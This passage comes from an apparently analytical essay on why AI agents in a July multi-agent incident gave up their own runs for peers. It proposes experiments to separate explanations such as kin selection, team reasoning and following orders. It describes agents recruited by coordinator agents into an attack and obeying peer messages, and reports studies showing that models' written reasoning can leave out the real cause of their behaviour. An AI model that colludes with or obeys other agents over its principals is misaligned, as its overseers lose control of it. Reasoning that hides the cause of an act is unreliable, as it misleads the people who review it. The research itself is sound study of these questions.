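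Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about goals or reasoning that observation alone can't supply. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that an agent doesn't systematically pick its worst option. The second row of the table is a more plausible alternative to the first, because an agent could easily make the mistake it describes. Researchers can ask an agent separately how many passes it expects from each option, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent used that comparison when it chose. In the collective-risk games, three models could usually identify the better plan but contributed about the same anyway.

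### Four explanations with the same condition

Even if we assume that agents reason well, several of the explanations in the worked game predict sacrifice under exactly the same condition:

| Explanation | What must be above zero |
|---|---|
| Training on the total number of passes | Change in the total: nd − p |
| Kin selection among identical copies, with a relatedness of 1 | Benefit to relatives minus cost: 1 × nd − p |
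| Commitment before roles are known | Each agent's expected gain from the draw: (nd − p)/(n + 1) |
| Team reasoning | The team's gain from the plan: nd − p |

All four are positive exactly when nd is greater than p, because each explanation counts everyone's passes equally. Commitment divides the result by n + 1, since each agent is equally likely to have any role, but this doesn't change its sign. An altruist that values every pass equally and an agent that fully identifies with the group follow the same rule.

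Researchers therefore can't distinguish these explanations by observing one sacrifice, or even many of the same kind. Suppose they keep p at 0.6 and raise the peers' total gain from 0.5 passes to 0.7. All four explanations predict that the agent will switch from carrying on to ending its run. Finding the switching point would still rule out some possibilities. If the agent switched only when its peers gained six passes, it would be giving each of their passes a tenth of the weight of its own, which is too little for a team reasoner that wants as many passes as possible.

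The July cases don't reveal a switching point, because the claims that recruits such as KAM1196A had heard put nd far above p.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers have to change conditions that matter in some explanations but not in others. The table below starts with an agent that has a moderate chance of passing and whose peers are copies of it. No other agent has told it what to do, it will never deal with its peers again, and its developer trained it on separate rewards. Each entry shows how one change affects the agent's willingness to sacrifice.

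| Explanation | Its own chance rises | More peers benefit | Peers run on another model | Another agent gives an order | Dealings are repeated | Training reward was shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for peers | Less | More | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Dislike of inequality | Less | Less | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Reciprocity | Less | Same | Same | Same | More | Same |
| Following orders | Less or same | Same | Same | More | Same | Same |
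| Habit of communicating | Less or same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Training on total passes | Less | More | Same | Same | Same | More |
| Kin selection among copies | Less | More | Less | Same | Same | Same |
| Commitment before roles are known | Less | More | Less | Same | Same | More |
| Team reasoning | Less | More | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Changing the agent's own chance is the least useful way to tell explanations apart by whether willingness to sacrifice rises or falls, because almost all of them predict that an agent with more to lose will be less willing.

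Some entries depend on further assumptions. An agent trained on total passes might help only copies if its training teams never included other models, and a team reasoner will help another model only if it counts that model as a teammate. To test repeated dealings, researchers have to offer a risk that the agent might survive, because nobody can return a favour to an agent whose run has ended. The entry for commitment in the last column is based on evidence that training on separate rewards teaches agents to back out. Only a developer could run that test properly, by training two models that differ only in how it shared out the rewards.

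Researchers must also ensure that each change affects only one thing. An order may persuade an agent that the group has checked the plan, so it can increase willingness even in an agent that places no value on obedience itself. Giving all the agents the same reliable estimate of the benefit would reduce this problem. Changing the recipient's model has a similar drawback. Cassel and colleagues found that a model's rate of apparent concern within a single setting could differ by up to 75 percentage points depending on the recipient. They suggest that a model might favour its own family because it expects relatives to reason as it does and so trusts them more. A preference for copies would then not prove kin selection or commitment.

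In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, people played simple games designed to separate different motives. They cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences in payoffs. They also became less willing to sacrifice for a fair outcome when others were unwilling to do so. A similar test for AI agents would tell some of them that their peers had refused to take risks for the group. An agent that only wanted its peers to pass would ignore this, while one that valued reciprocity would become less willing to take such risks itself.

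Each test would need many runs. If an agent normally makes the sacrifice half the time, researchers would need about 90 runs with a change and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Testing when an agent judges a plan

The table's rows for concern for peers and team reasoning are identical. The joint experiment in which each agent doubts its partner could distinguish the two, because it makes coordination matter. King's die test instead addresses whether agents value the group's success or are following a selfish policy that they would have accepted before learning their roles.

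In that test, a stranger helps the swarm on any roll but a six, provided it predicts that the swarm would do it a favour after a six. Suppose the help is worth 30 passes and the favour (in King's version, mining some Bitcoin) uses up computing time worth six. Before the roll, agreeing is worth

5/6 × 30 − 1/6 × 6 = 24 passes.

After a six, the only effect of agreeing is the loss of six passes, so the test separates agents that stick to the earlier policy from agents that consider only their present choice. Team reasoners could do either, depending on whether they ask what is best for the team now or what plan the team should have adopted earlier.

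Agreement would therefore show when the agents evaluate a plan, but not whose passes they value. A second version could test this by offering only one agent help worth 0.3 of a pass, in return for a favour that lowers that agent's chance of passing by 0.06. A selfish agent committed to good policies should accept this version but refuse one in which its own chance falls and only its peers would have gained. A committed altruist should accept both.

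Researchers could also test commitment by telling an agent that it was always going to be the one asked to give up a run, and that no peer would ever have done the same for it. A selfish agent would then have had no reason to accept the arrangement in advance, but an altruist's reasons would be unchanged.

### What the July records could still show

Some evidence about orders may already exist. Graber proposes comparing agents that reached the board in the same hour with the same remaining budget. If those whose assignments came directly or indirectly from a coordinator attacked earlier or more often, then individual coordinators influenced them beyond the effect of the public news on the board.

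The published data aren't enough to answer this because they don't record who assigned work to whom. They give each agent's model family and the times when it started and stopped running, first read and wrote to the board, and began and ended its attack. For assignments that led back to PHASEONE[big], there is only a total of nine agents out of 30, and in so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to a half. Graber therefore asks METR or OpenAI to add one column showing whether and when each agent first received such an assignment. The time is essential because an assignment that arrived after an agent had started attacking can't have caused it to start.

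Even with that column, the comparison wouldn't be as good as an experiment, because coordinators may have approached agents that already seemed willing or had announced they were poisoned. Matching agents by arrival and budget wouldn't correct for this, since the published timeline doesn't record beliefs. To study sacrifice rather than participation in the attack, investigators would need the same information for every agent a recruiter approached.

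### What stated reasons add

The agents' written reasoning seems to offer a shortcut. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, different agents gave reasons that correspond to different explanations. Each reason also implies a change that should make the agent less willing:

| Reason in the transcript | Change that should matter |
|---|---|
| The information would help peers | Tell the agent that nobody can use it |
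| The agent was going to fail anyway | Tell it that it can still pass |
| It should obey the collective | Remove the order but keep the benefit |
| It should honour its promise | Remove the earlier promise |

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they help predict what a model does after someone edits its prompt. Their automated system collects 30 responses to a prompt, picks out a surprising behaviour and tests possible causes with 5 to 15 experiments. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model always chose it and mentioned in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the show was last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's position was therefore a more important cause than its fame,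 which hadn't changed.

A model's reasoning can also leave out the cause of its behaviour altogether. A user asked the same model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but 29 of 30 responses described a Wilson who sought peace. In 27 of them, the reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When the researchers replaced his name with an invented one, only 3 of 30 responses described a peace-seeker. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson apparently overrode the request.

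Asking a model to explain its behaviour afterwards didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave other models a transcript and asked them to predict how edits would affect the original model's behaviour. Neither the original model's explanation nor three tools that read a model's internal activity improved their predictions. Training did help models predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those effects just as well, so there was no sign that the models had special access to the causes of their own behaviour.

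The July transcripts still have some value despite these results. Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, mostly in models much weaker than OpenAI's, and didn't measure how often written reasoning is misleading. Predictions from transcripts were somewhat more accurate when the transcripts included reasoning, though the two sets of transcripts also showed different behaviours. It is sensible to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it.

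Suppose researchers recreate KAM1196A's situation and the agent agrees to the sacrifice in 24 of 30 runs. It agrees in 22 when they tell it that it can pass, but in only 5 when they remove ARVO36861B's message. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is 15 points or less. By that standard, the message affected the agent's choice but being poisoned did not, even if the agent mentioned being poisoned in every run.

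The message combined an order, a reminder of a promise and a claim about saving hundreds of runs, so the researchers would next have to test the message with each part removed separately. They would also have to edit the agent's earlier reasoning to match, because an agent that could still read about its promise might still act on it. Outside researchers could try this now with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with the main model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident.
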